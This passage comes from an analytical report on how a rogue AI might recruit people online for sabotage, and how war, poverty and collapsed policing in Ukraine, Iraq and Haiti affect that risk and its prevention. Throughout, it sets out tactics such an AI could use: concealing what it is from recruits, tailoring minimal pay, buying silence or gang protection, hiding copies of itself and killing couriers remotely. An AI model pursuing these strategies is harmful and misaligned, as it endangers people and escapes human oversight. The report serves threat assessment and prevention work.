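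The researchers relied on what the men told them, and men who had received help might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The comparison involving men who were waiting for money is weaker than the main one, because a supply problem, rather than the lottery, determined who was waiting. Still, the trial shows that a small change in lawful income can affect how much illegal work people do, even among men who have already fought in a war.

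### Where more unemployment went with fewer attacks

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, found that places in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines where unemployment rose tended to have fewer attacks on government forces and their allies. This seems to contradict the idea that idle men join insurgencies, which predicts more attacks as unemployment rises. The paper compared unemployment surveys with attack records for districts in Afghanistan and Iraq and provinces in the Philippines, allowing for lasting differences between places and for nationwide trends.

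The link between higher unemployment and fewer attacks is statistically weak in Afghanistan and stronger in the Philippines, and its statistical strength comes mainly from combining those two countries with Iraq. The size of the effect is less clear. For Iraq, the working paper equates a rise in unemployment from 10% to 11% with 0.74 fewer attacks per 1,000 people each quarter. It describes this as about three times the average rate, but an average district could not lose more attacks than it had.

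Berman and colleagues do not claim that unemployment prevents attacks, and they offer several other explanations. Checkpoints and blast walls can stop insurgents but also keep people from getting to work. Insurgents may fight hardest for prosperous districts because those are worth controlling. Informants may also become cheaper. If a family has lost its income, a $50 reward buys more information, so soldiers can find insurgents before they attack.

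To test these ideas, the researchers measured how often insurgents in Iraq and the Philippines attacked government forces without killing civilians. Insurgents generally try to avoid civilian deaths because angry neighbours give soldiers information. In Iraq, about 92% of attacks killed no civilians, but that share fell as unemployment rose, particularly in densely populated districts. Insurgents under pressure may have switched to cruder methods, such as bombs set off by a sensor instead of by a person watching the road. Either cheaper informants or tighter security could explain such a switch, and the data can't distinguish between them.

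These findings are compatible with those from Liberia and Colombia. Blattman and Annan measured what individual men chose to do, while Berman and colleagues counted attacks, which also depend on soldiers, informants and walls. More people could therefore be willing to join even as attacks fall. The Colombian study also used price changes that came from outside the country, whereas in Iraq the fighting and the measures against it were destroying jobs.

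Around 350 quantitative studies have tested whether commodity prices affect conflict, and their results disagree. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found no effect on average. But higher prices for farm goods tend to reduce conflict, while higher oil prices tend to increase it, as Dube and Vargas found. On balance, the evidence favours an opportunity-cost effect that other effects of war can easily outweigh.

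### How far this applies to a few online recruits

Berman and colleagues list three assumptions behind the opportunity-cost argument: an insurgent can't hold a job at the same time, insurgency takes little skill, and insurgent groups are short of recruits. Only the assumption about skill may hold for people hired by a rogue AI. Most errands need little skill, but they leave time for a job, and a plan that needs five people will rarely fail for lack of city residents looking for money.

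Unemployment might therefore affect the quality of an AI's recruits more than their number. Berman and colleagues cite research by Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, who found fewer Palestinian suicide attacks when unemployment was higher. In related work, the three economists found that high unemployment let militant groups recruit better-educated and more experienced attackers. An AI hiring in a city where the power company has laid off its engineers could likewise ask for someone who knows how a substation works. It could also find a respectable former manager to sign a lease, since a landlord would be less likely to doubt a former manager than a teenager.

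Unemployment may also make informants cheaper, which is more encouraging for police. The British authorities in Malaya offered insurgents money to surrender, with more for higher ranks, and paid informants 75% of an insurgent's sum if their information led to his capture or death. Police could offer similar rewards for information about hired saboteurs, but neighbours may know too little to help. Villagers can hardly miss an insurgent who sleeps and hides weapons in their village, but a courier's neighbours may only see him looking at his phone.

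A building full of computers is easier to notice because it is warm and noisy, uses a lot of electricity, and has drivers, cleaners and a landlord coming and going. Any of them might report it for a month's wages, so cheap informants could be most useful against the leaseholder. But an AI can also pay people for silence or for information about the police, and poverty lowers those prices too.

An insurgency may also lose recruits and gain informants because people hate what it stands for. An AI can avoid this by not saying what it is. Gherus told reporters he was against the war and hadn't wanted to harm Ukraine, which suggests a handler can hire people who would refuse if they knew who they were helping.

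### Paying less in poorer places

A participant in RUSI's workshop said that handlers offer Ukrainians about 10% of Western European pay. The remark was about nationality, so it may include Ukrainians living in Poland or Germany. RUSI gives no list of offers to support this one person's account. Handlers may offer Ukrainians less because Ukrainians have fewer alternatives, but they may also be giving them simpler tasks.

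Other evidence suggests that poverty is only part of the explanation. ICCT found that most recruits who travelled to another country for a job received a few hundred euros, while committed Kremlin supporters often got several thousand, probably because they were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Moldovans with similar tasks in Ukraine also received very different offers. According to Slidstvo.Info, another man was promised $1,000 to burn military vehicles in 2024, ten times what Gherus and Lupu were to share.

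If recruits can be hired for roughly a tenth of Western European pay, the main effect is that an AI can afford replacements. A budget for five people in Western Europe would pay for fifty at the lower rate, and even one replacement for each job greatly improves a plan's chances. An AI could save more by tailoring each offer. It could ask an applicant about his rent, debts and last job, which would sound like ordinary questions from an employer, and then offer about the least he seems likely to accept. A human handler could do this too, but probably not for hundreds of people at once.

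Very low pay also makes recruits less reliable. Someone who expects $50 for a night's work has little reason to stay loyal if the police offer $100, and he may take the travel money and stay at home. Even in a poor country, a handler who wants reliable people might have to pay well above the lowest amount anyone will accept.

### Who a handler can actually reach

Ukraine can draft men aged 25 to 60, and mobilisation removes many of the people a saboteur's handler might want, including some of the unemployed. It also creates job vacancies for those who remain. But the draft could push some men towards anonymous work. A man hiding from it can't easily take a registered job, so an offer of cash for an errand may appeal to him, although he risks meeting a patrol whenever he goes out.

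Emigration moves potential recruits to other countries, where a handler can still reach them. The Ukrainian refugees in ICCT's dataset included unaccompanied teenagers with no stable income. A refugee in Warsaw may be as short of money as he was at home, but he has a reliable phone connection and can walk to a target, so a handler who recruits him is more likely to get the task completed. The refugee is also more likely to go to prison, because he is in a country with working police and courts.

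Displaced people in Sudan may need money more urgently than almost anyone else, but they are much harder to hire online. A blackout in February 2024 cut off most of the country's phone and internet service. A handler has to find someone with a working phone and a shared language, then pay him in a form he can spend. An AI could overcome the language barrier by writing fluent Arabic, but it would still need a working network to reach people. Labour-hire platforms may not operate there, just as RentAHuman's tasks were unavailable in Iran.

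War also gives people reasons to distrust strangers. Anyone who photographs a bridge near a front line risks being beaten or arrested as a spy, so recruiters can struggle to fill even an errand that looks lawful. Suspicion is a weaker obstacle to recruiting in a neighbouring country at peace. Andrei Curăraru, a Moldovan security expert, told Slidstvo.Info's partners that Moldova suits recruiters because its people are poor, can travel to Ukraine fairly easily and speak the handlers' language. For sabotage in a war zone, recruiters may well do better in a poor neighbouring country with similar ties than in the country with the highest unemployment.

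### Jobs and cash as prevention

Governments and aid agencies could try to make lawful work pay better than the handler does. India's 2005 rural employment law entitled each rural household to 100 days of public work a year at the minimum wage. A similar scheme near a front line could pay displaced people to clear rubble or repair roads. They would have an income and a familiar employer, so an offer from an anonymous account would stand out more.

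Public work would be less effective at keeping people from doing tasks for a rogue AI than at keeping them out of an insurgency, because a man with a full-time job could still collect a parcel on his way home. Berman and colleagues also warn that short-term job schemes meant to reduce political violence may be misguided. They prefer small projects that improve local services, because people who are better served may be more willing to tell the authorities what they know. Any scheme also has to keep its money away from armed groups, as the thefts of Colombian oil royalties show.

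Cash support may do more for people who need money too badly to ask questions. Someone who knows he can pay this month's rent has time to ask why a client won't give a name, and can turn the job down if he gets no answer. People who aren't fit for work can also receive cash. Lupu has epilepsy, and his mother said employers dismissed him when they learned of it or saw a seizure, so a scheme that offered only road repairs might not have helped him.

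The Liberian men who were expecting money later stayed away from the mercenary recruiters, which suggests that payments should continue over time instead of arriving all at once. One likely reason is that going to Côte d'Ivoire could have meant missing the payment. Continuing payments would work less well against online handlers, because a courier can do an errand one day and still collect his support the next.

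A government could instead stop the payments to anyone convicted of working for a handler. Suppose a man receives €50 a month for a year and thinks there is a 2% chance of punishment. The threat of losing the full €600 would add only €12 to the expected cost of the job, so it would hardly deter him. Cutting off a convicted man's support could also punish his family. The payments would probably do more good by making recipients less desperate, which doesn't require a condition.

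No country could afford to support everyone a handler might approach, least of all Sudan. The known cases suggest narrower groups to support, including people just out of prison, refugees without a stable income and people with urgent debts. Among 10,000 such people, perhaps a handful would ever receive an offer, so preventing sabotage would rarely justify the expense by itself. It is easier to justify help that these people need anyway, such as permission for refugees to work, a small grant on release from prison and emergency loans for people who might otherwise take money from a stranger on Telegram.

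## What happens when police and courts stop working

War can give a person more reason to take a stranger's offer, and it can also make it less likely that anyone will arrest him for it. A state gets from a crime to a punishment in roughly seven steps, and war can break any of them:

| Step | How war can break it |
|---|---|
| Patrol | Officers die, desert, or leave to fight or guard bases |
| Report | Phone networks fail, or witnesses fear revenge |
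| Investigation | Fires destroy records, and detectives can't reach the scene |
| Arrest | The suspect is in an area police can't enter |
| Detention | Cells are full or in ruins |
| Trial | Judges flee, courts close and witnesses scatter |
| Prison | Attackers or the government let the prisoners out |

When one step between a crime and a conviction fails, the others can become nearly useless. Suppose that in peacetime people report 60% of the crimes that hired people commit. Police identify a suspect in half of those cases, arrest 80% of the suspects and hold 90% of them until trial, and courts convict 80% of the defendants. With these invented figures, about 17% of the crimes end in a conviction. If fighting cuts the arrest rate to 5% and changes nothing else, the share falls to about 1%. Even if police then identified a suspect in every reported case, the share would only rise to about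 2%.

In the year after a December 2024 massacre in Wharf Jérémie, a district of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, investigators heard 70 witnesses and identified some of the alleged killers. They arrested nobody because they were still waiting for warrants, according to a January report by the United Nations (2026). In March the public prosecutor asked for warrants against ten people, but a July report by the United Nations (2026) found little progress since.

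A failure late in the process also damages the earlier steps. Witnesses have little reason to name a suspect who will be free within a week. Over a weekend in March 2024, gangs broke open the two main prisons in the Port-au-Prince area and more than 4,000 prisoners escaped, which undid years of police work. The UN has since given Haiti's prisons 13 digital cameras, partly so that police have a photograph of anyone who escapes.

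### Iraq after April 2003

Iraq lost most of its police in a few days. Perito's *The Coalition Provisional Authority's Experience with Public Security in Iraq* (2005) recounts that the police disappeared when American troops reached Baghdad on 9 April 2003, although senior US officials had expected the Iraqi police and army to keep order after the invasion. Many officers had gone home to protect their families. The National's *Iraq invasion: how a failed effort to rebuild Iraq's police fuelled chaos* (2023) cites one count of 90 burnt police stations in Baghdad. Looters also burnt the interior ministry.

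The occupation authorities called Baghdad's police back to work on 2 May and later ordered all former officers in the country to return by 3 July, according to the US Army history *ON POINT II*. By then, a separate order aimed at members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party had removed most of the interior ministry's leaders almost overnight. The police were the only part of Saddam's security network to survive as an institution, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Officers therefore had a force to return to, though often without a station, files or a chain of command.

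The occupation authorities dissolved Iraq's army in May 2003. *Security Sector Reform*, a section of Britain's Iraq Inquiry report, notes that the order did not stop former soldiers from applying to join the new army, though the rules on Baath party members still applied to them. But in the meantime, hundreds of thousands of men with military training were out of work in a country with very little policing.

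Armed groups were soon paying people to attack the occupying forces, including by planting roadside bombs. In October 2003 Major General Raymond Odierno, who commanded a US division north of Baghdad, said his officers had at first put the price at about $100 for an attack and $500 for a successful one. By October they thought it was $1,000 to $2,000 for an attack and $3,000 to $5,000 for a successful one. If those estimates were right, the price had risen sharply even though hardly any police were looking for the attackers, and one likely reason is that soldiers were shooting at them.

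So the work was still dangerous after the police collapsed, but people now risked death instead of prison. That may deter people at least as well, but it produces less information, because a man killed by soldiers can't tell anyone who paid him.

USIP's *Policing Iraq* argues that the occupiers' failure to control murder, robbery and kidnapping angered ordinary Iraqis and fuelled early support for the insurgency. People who have given up on reporting kidnappings to the police are also unlikely to report a stranger who pays well for an odd errand.

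### Haiti

Gangs in Haiti have broken almost every step in the process of arresting and prosecuting people, even though the country isn't at war with another. Since February 2024 they have made coordinated attacks on police stations, prisons, the airport and the places where the state collects revenue, according to the United Nations. *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026) reported in March that one in four Haitians lives in an area that gangs control.

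The police had 13,414 officers in November 2025, or about 1.1 for every 1,000 people, compared with more than three in the EU. Fourteen officers died violently in the three months to November, and gangs had reportedly seized two of the force's armoured vehicles. That month, prosecutors in 18 jurisdictions went on strike over pay and working conditions.

Haiti still detains people. On 30 June 2026 its prisons held 7,563 people, 313% of their capacity. Each prisoner had an average of 0.31 square metres, about the area of five sheets of A4 paper. But 82% of them were still waiting for a trial.

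Much of the Haitian state's response to gangs now consists of killing suspects. Between July and September 2026, operations against gangs, some of them supported by a private military company, killed at least 514 people, according to Infobae's *La violencia de las pandillas dejó más de 4,500 muertos en Haití* (2026). Africa Global Village's *Haiti* reports that more than 16% of the victims had no link to gangs. The UN also documented 44 cases in which police allegedly executed someone or tried to, up from 14 in the previous quarter. If police kill a courier hired by a rogue AI, they can't question him about other recruits or the location of the AI's computers.

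The gains have been hard to keep. In April the prime minister told the UN Security Council that the authorities were slowly retaking parts of the capital, according to Africanews' *Haitian PM says gang suppression force is making an impact in Port-au-Prince* (2026). By autumn, gang members whom police had driven out of the Bel Air and La Saline districts earlier in the year had regained a foothold there. This is especially dangerous for witnesses. In the Cité Soleil district, gunmen killed two residents who had reported that a gang leader had drawn up his own list of candidates for municipal posts.

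### Ukraine

Ukraine is fighting a far larger war than Haiti is, yet its police and courts regularly catch and try people whom Russia has recruited. In the case of Victor Gherus, the Moldovan railway arsonist described earlier, investigators obtained his messages and a court convicted him ten months after the fire.

Investigators never found out who had hired Gherus. According to Slidstvo.Info, the judges' detention order stated that investigators had been unable to identify the handler. He used the name Denis Stanciu, which the authorities think was an alias, and paid in cryptocurrency. In the messages, he complained that Gherus's video showed only a smouldering rag and said nobody would pay for it. The published evidence would look the same if Stanciu had been an AI.

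In most Ukrainian sabotage verdicts, the handler is an "unidentified person", according to *Вироки замість легких грошей*, an analysis of several dozen court decisions by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. One reason may be that Russia's services usually try to keep at least two layers of intermediaries between themselves and a recruit, as a European official said in Ukrinform's *Former Wagner operatives help Russia organize sabotage across Europe*.

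In February 2024, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, deceived a Russian military intelligence officer who wanted to sabotage a drone factory in Lviv. His recruit was working under SBU control. The SBU staged an explosion and a large fire using 70 tyres, 50 litres of petrol, smoke bombs and stun grenades. The officer received a video and believed the operation had succeeded. This is good evidence that police can fool a distant human handler who relies on footage. Some handlers make this harder by requiring an app that stamps the video with the time and location, or by asking the recruit to show a code word and make a hand gesture.

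Fakty ICTV's *Підпали, вибухівка і диверсії* (2026) reports the newest official figures. The SBU and prosecutors say that Russia recruited 365 Ukrainian minors for sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026. Minors made up 26.4% of all recruits, which implies a total of about 1,380. But prosecutors have named only 45 recruited minors as suspects since the full-scale invasion began. Courts have convicted 23 of them, and the other 22 are on trial.

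It isn't clear what happened to the rest. Some were probably under 14, the age from which Ukraine prosecutes children for certain serious crimes, and the two agencies may count different things. Handlers often tell teenagers, in many cases falsely, that they are too young to be punished. But in all the cases involving minors that 24 Канал analysed, the court suspended the sentence.

Ukraine registered 233 criminal cases for sabotage by people of any age in 2025 and convicted 17 people. Many cases registered in one year reach a verdict in another, so these figures don't mean that only 7% of suspects are convicted. A man in Cherkasy who burnt railway equipment in February 2026 received 15 years that December, according to UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026). But three relatives whom the SBU arrested in June 2024 while they were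 preparing to derail a freight train weren't sentenced until September 2026, LB.ua reports. Two received life and the third 15 years.

The SBU's claims about its success need some caution. In February 2025 its deputy head said that the SBU and police had found the perpetrator in every case, according to 24 Канал's *СБУ та Нацполіція встановили 497 осіб, причетних до організації диверсій* (2025). If the claim covers only fires the SBU had already identified as sabotage, it leaves out any that looked like accidents. The SBU also has an interest in making arrest seem certain.

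A high arrest rate hasn't ended attacks linked to Russian recruitment in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports that Ukrainian police have seen these attacks rise sharply since 2024. Arrests may still have prevented many others, since the SBU says it detained many recruits while they were preparing attacks.

War also helps handlers deceive and kill people. LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine, plots attacks on military* (2026) reports that some pose as SBU officers on the phone and tell elderly Ukrainians that a task is "in the interests of the state". This lie is more believable during a war, when the state might well ask for secret help, and an AI could easily tell it too. According to UNN's *Sabotage and terrorist attacks*, the SBU says that handlers have detonated bombs remotely while the recruit was still nearby, which eliminates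 a witness and avoids having to pay the recruit. An AI could do the same to stop a courier from talking.

Russian investigators also say they are catching more recruits, with 196 minors caught for involvement in sabotage or terrorism in the first half of 2026, up from 88 a year earlier, according to the Russian news service NSN. They say Ukrainian intelligence recruited the minors. These claims are hard to check, but they suggest that Russia too still has the police and courts to pursue such people.

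Ukraine and Iraq differ mostly in whether the state survived. Ukraine's government held its capital, kept paying its police and judges, and gained strong reasons to watch for saboteurs. Even in the Kharkiv region, close to the front, investigators gathered enough evidence to convict a handyman of setting fire to railway equipment, according to UA.News' *A Russian intelligence agent was convicted in Ukraine*. But Ukrainian police can't arrest anyone in the areas Russia occupies. A rogue AI's recruits could therefore face intense surveillance in one Ukrainian town and no Ukrainian police in another a short drive away.

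### Whether emergency powers catch more guilty people

Governments at war usually give their police more power. Much of Ukraine has a night curfew, so a man carrying petrol at 2 a.m. is conspicuous. Suspects are also less likely to be released. In July 2025, the authorities arrested a group of suspected arsonists and held them without the possibility of bail, according to LB.ua. The police had also identified a 13-year-old girl; she and her mother had allegedly burnt a railway cabinet and a military vehicle.

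These powers let the state hold more people, but not necessarily more guilty ones. In February 2004 the International Committee of the Red Cross reported that some coalition intelligence officers estimated the coalition had arrested 70% to 90% of its detainees in Iraq by mistake. Those estimates were informal, but even half that rate would have meant that thousands of innocent people were detained and that their relatives had new reasons not to help the authorities.

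El Salvador offers the strongest evidence that mass detention can reduce crime, even when many of the people detained are innocent. It has arrested more than 80,000 people since declaring a state of emergency in March 2022 to fight gangs. Murders, which were already falling, have dropped to a small fraction of their former level. The government has released thousands of detainees as innocent, and human rights groups think many more innocent people are still in prison.

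Mass detention of the kind El Salvador used against its gangs would probably work much less well against a rogue AI. The gangs had a limited number of members, many of whom the police or their neighbours already knew, and replacing them took time. An AI can hire someone with no record or criminal contacts an hour after its last courier is arrested. To cut off the AI's supply of workers, a government would have to detain almost everyone who might accept a job online.

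The published Ukrainian cases suggest a more useful approach, which is to use exceptional powers to stop suspects from leaving or destroying evidence while investigators do fairly ordinary work. The evidence in these cases consists mainly of phones, videos, fuel and messages to the handler, which police could also collect in peacetime. But the SBU chooses which cases to publicise, and it is unlikely to publicise mistaken detentions. A better test would count everyone detained under the wartime rules and see how many the courts later convicted, acquitted or never tried.

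Ukraine rewards cooperation. A court sentenced two unemployed men who destroyed an electricity substation in the Zakarpattia region to nine years each after taking their help into account, according to Censor.NET's *FSB agents who carried out arson attacks in Zakarpattia sentenced*. Their sentences were much shorter than the 15 years the Cherkasy arsonist received, which gives other recruits a reason to talk.

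### Soldiers, occupiers and the United Nations

If local police disappear, others may be able to make arrests, including an occupying army. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, part of a 1907 treaty on the laws of war, requires an occupying power to do everything it can to restore public order and safety, while respecting the country's existing laws unless it absolutely can't. An occupier can therefore arrest people without the consent of the government it has displaced, unlike a foreign police force in peacetime.

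The United States and Britain had this duty in Iraq, but Perito points out that US forces had neither the training nor the equipment to control public disorder. Soldiers can surround a building more easily than detectives can, but they rarely speak the local language or know who usually lives there. A court may also need a witness statement from a soldier whose unit has since gone home.

The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupier detain civilians without trial for imperative reasons of security, though they can appeal. At the peak in 2007, US forces held more than 20,000 people in Iraq. Detention can stop a bomb-maker from making bombs, but it can also introduce him to people who share his aims. In 2004, the detainees included Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who later led Islamic State.

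A government that invaded another country to seize a rogue AI's computers could become responsible for policing the surrounding area. The invasion might also have driven away the local officers who knew useful details, such as which warehouse had started using ten times as much electricity.

The United Nations has twice taken over the whole process of arrest and prosecution. It took charge of Kosovo in June 1999, after Serbian forces withdrew, and its police had full powers of arrest. Six months later, only about 2,000 of the roughly 4,700 authorised officers were there, and the force took more than a year to approach full strength. In the meantime NATO soldiers made many of the arrests. Local judges faced threats, and some favoured their own ethnic group, so the UN began appointing foreign judges in February 2000.

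In East Timor, militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed much of the territory in September 1999, and nearly all the judges left with the Indonesian administration. The UN took over in October. An Australian-led military force detained suspects before the UN swore in the first East Timorese judges in January 2000. Most of these judges had no experience on the bench. UN police were slow to arrive, and trials for serious crimes took more than a year to start.

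So even a basic system took roughly a year to build in two territories, one with about two million people and the other with fewer than one million. Haiti has nearly 12 million. Its UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force, which supports the police without replacing them, made 14 arrests in its first targeted operation in June 2026 and had 1,083 military personnel that July. In October the UN's envoy was still asking for its full deployment, according to ABC Color's *La ONU pide un calendario electoral "realista" en Haití ante la violencia* (2026). An AI that needed a building for only a few months could have finished with it before a mission like this became effective.

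When police and courts stop working, armed groups sometimes quickly replace them with their own. The Tamil Tigers ran police and courts in northern Sri Lanka, and Taliban courts were settling disputes in rural Afghanistan years before the Taliban took Kabul. Such a group may notice a stranger unloading computers for a rogue AI sooner than a detective would, but it will act in its own interest. It could punish him, sell him to a foreign government or recruit him.

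In Haiti, residents have formed self-defence brigades. The interior ministry has begun registering "peace brigadiers", whose manual forbids them to arrest people or administer popular justice, according to Haitian Truth's *Haïti : mécanique des violences, l'ONU indexe plusieurs personnalités politiques dans un rapport*. UN experts found that many of these groups commit abuses and own illegal weapons. The UN's July report said that such groups and spontaneous mobs had killed at least 87 people they suspected of working with gangs or of other offences, most often theft. If they caught a courier working for a rogue AI, they might kill the courier before an investigator could question them.

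### Whether a rogue AI would choose a collapsed state

Most of what a rogue AI needs is harder to get in a country without working police. It would have some advantages there, because nobody would check who had leased a warehouse, and a hired person could break the law with little fear of prison.

Electricity is the most obvious problem for an AI running its own computers. A server with eight advanced AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, and a diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres for each kilowatt-hour. Ten such servers would need about 720 litres a day, even without cooling. In Port-au-Prince, a lorry would have to bring that fuel along roads where gangs can stop it. Solar panels and a satellite link would avoid some of these deliveries, but people nearby would see the equipment.

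Armed groups would be at least as dangerous to the AI as a police raid. Extortion is a core source of income for Haiti's gangs, according to Global Issues' *Haiti crisis at breaking point as gangs tighten grip* (2026). The UN's envoy told the Security Council that they demand money from businesses and public transport (United Nations, *Time to ‘Turn the Tide of Violence’*). A gang that found a building full of expensive computers could steal them or demand more money every month, while police have to follow rules about what they may take.

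A wealthy AI could try to buy protection from a gang. UN experts found that Haiti's gangs stay strong partly because political, economic and security figures support them when convenient, according to Boston 25 News' *Report offers new insight into Haitian gangs as general election looms*. A gang may not care whether its money comes from a politician or an AI. But no court would enforce the agreement, and the group protecting the AI might not last. Viv Ansanm, the alliance of gangs that attacked the prisons in 2024, has since split, and its former members are fighting each other.

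A rogue AI's best targets, such as advanced chips, large data centres and laboratories that could make dangerous materials, are mostly in countries with working police. Someone in Port-au-Prince can't carry out a task inside a data centre in Virginia, and an AI may struggle even to pay him if local banks are closed and nobody nearby will exchange cryptocurrency.

A collapsed state might be more useful to a rogue AI for storing a copy of itself than for running one. A copy on a few disks needs no electricity, and someone could keep it in a drawer for years without police looking for it. But that person might sell the disks or lose them while fleeing, and would have to move them somewhere with better power and equipment before the copy could do much.

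A rogue AI could hire people in a country where police and courts have stopped working and send them to one where they still function. Handlers in Europe already move recruits between countries. Two foreigners, one of them recruited on Telegram, checked into a hotel near Chernivtsi in western Ukraine and set fire to an administrative building the next day. Police arrested them in November 2025, and each was sentenced to 12 years in prison, according to Censor.NET's *Arson attacks ordered by Russia*.

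Those men came from a neighbouring country, which made the journey fairly easy. Haitians need visas for most rich countries, and in April and May 2026 other governments sent 42,778 of them home, almost all from the Dominican Republic. It would be easier for an AI to send a Moldovan. If a recruit from a collapsed state got through, police might struggle to identify him, since fires may have destroyed his country's records. If he got home before they arrested him, the government that received the extradition request might be unable to enter his neighbourhood.

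When one country's courts break down, another country's courts can sometimes take over. In July 2021 gunmen killed Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, at his home. Many of the suspects were former Colombian soldiers recruited by a Florida security company, and some said they had expected to work as bodyguards. A Haitian judge indicted 51 people, but an appeal court overturned his order in October 2025, and a new judge was still hearing witnesses in mid-2026. Because part of the plot took place in the United States, American prosecutors could bring their own case against the suspects they could get into custody. By March 2024 a federal court in Miami had sentenced five men to life in prison.
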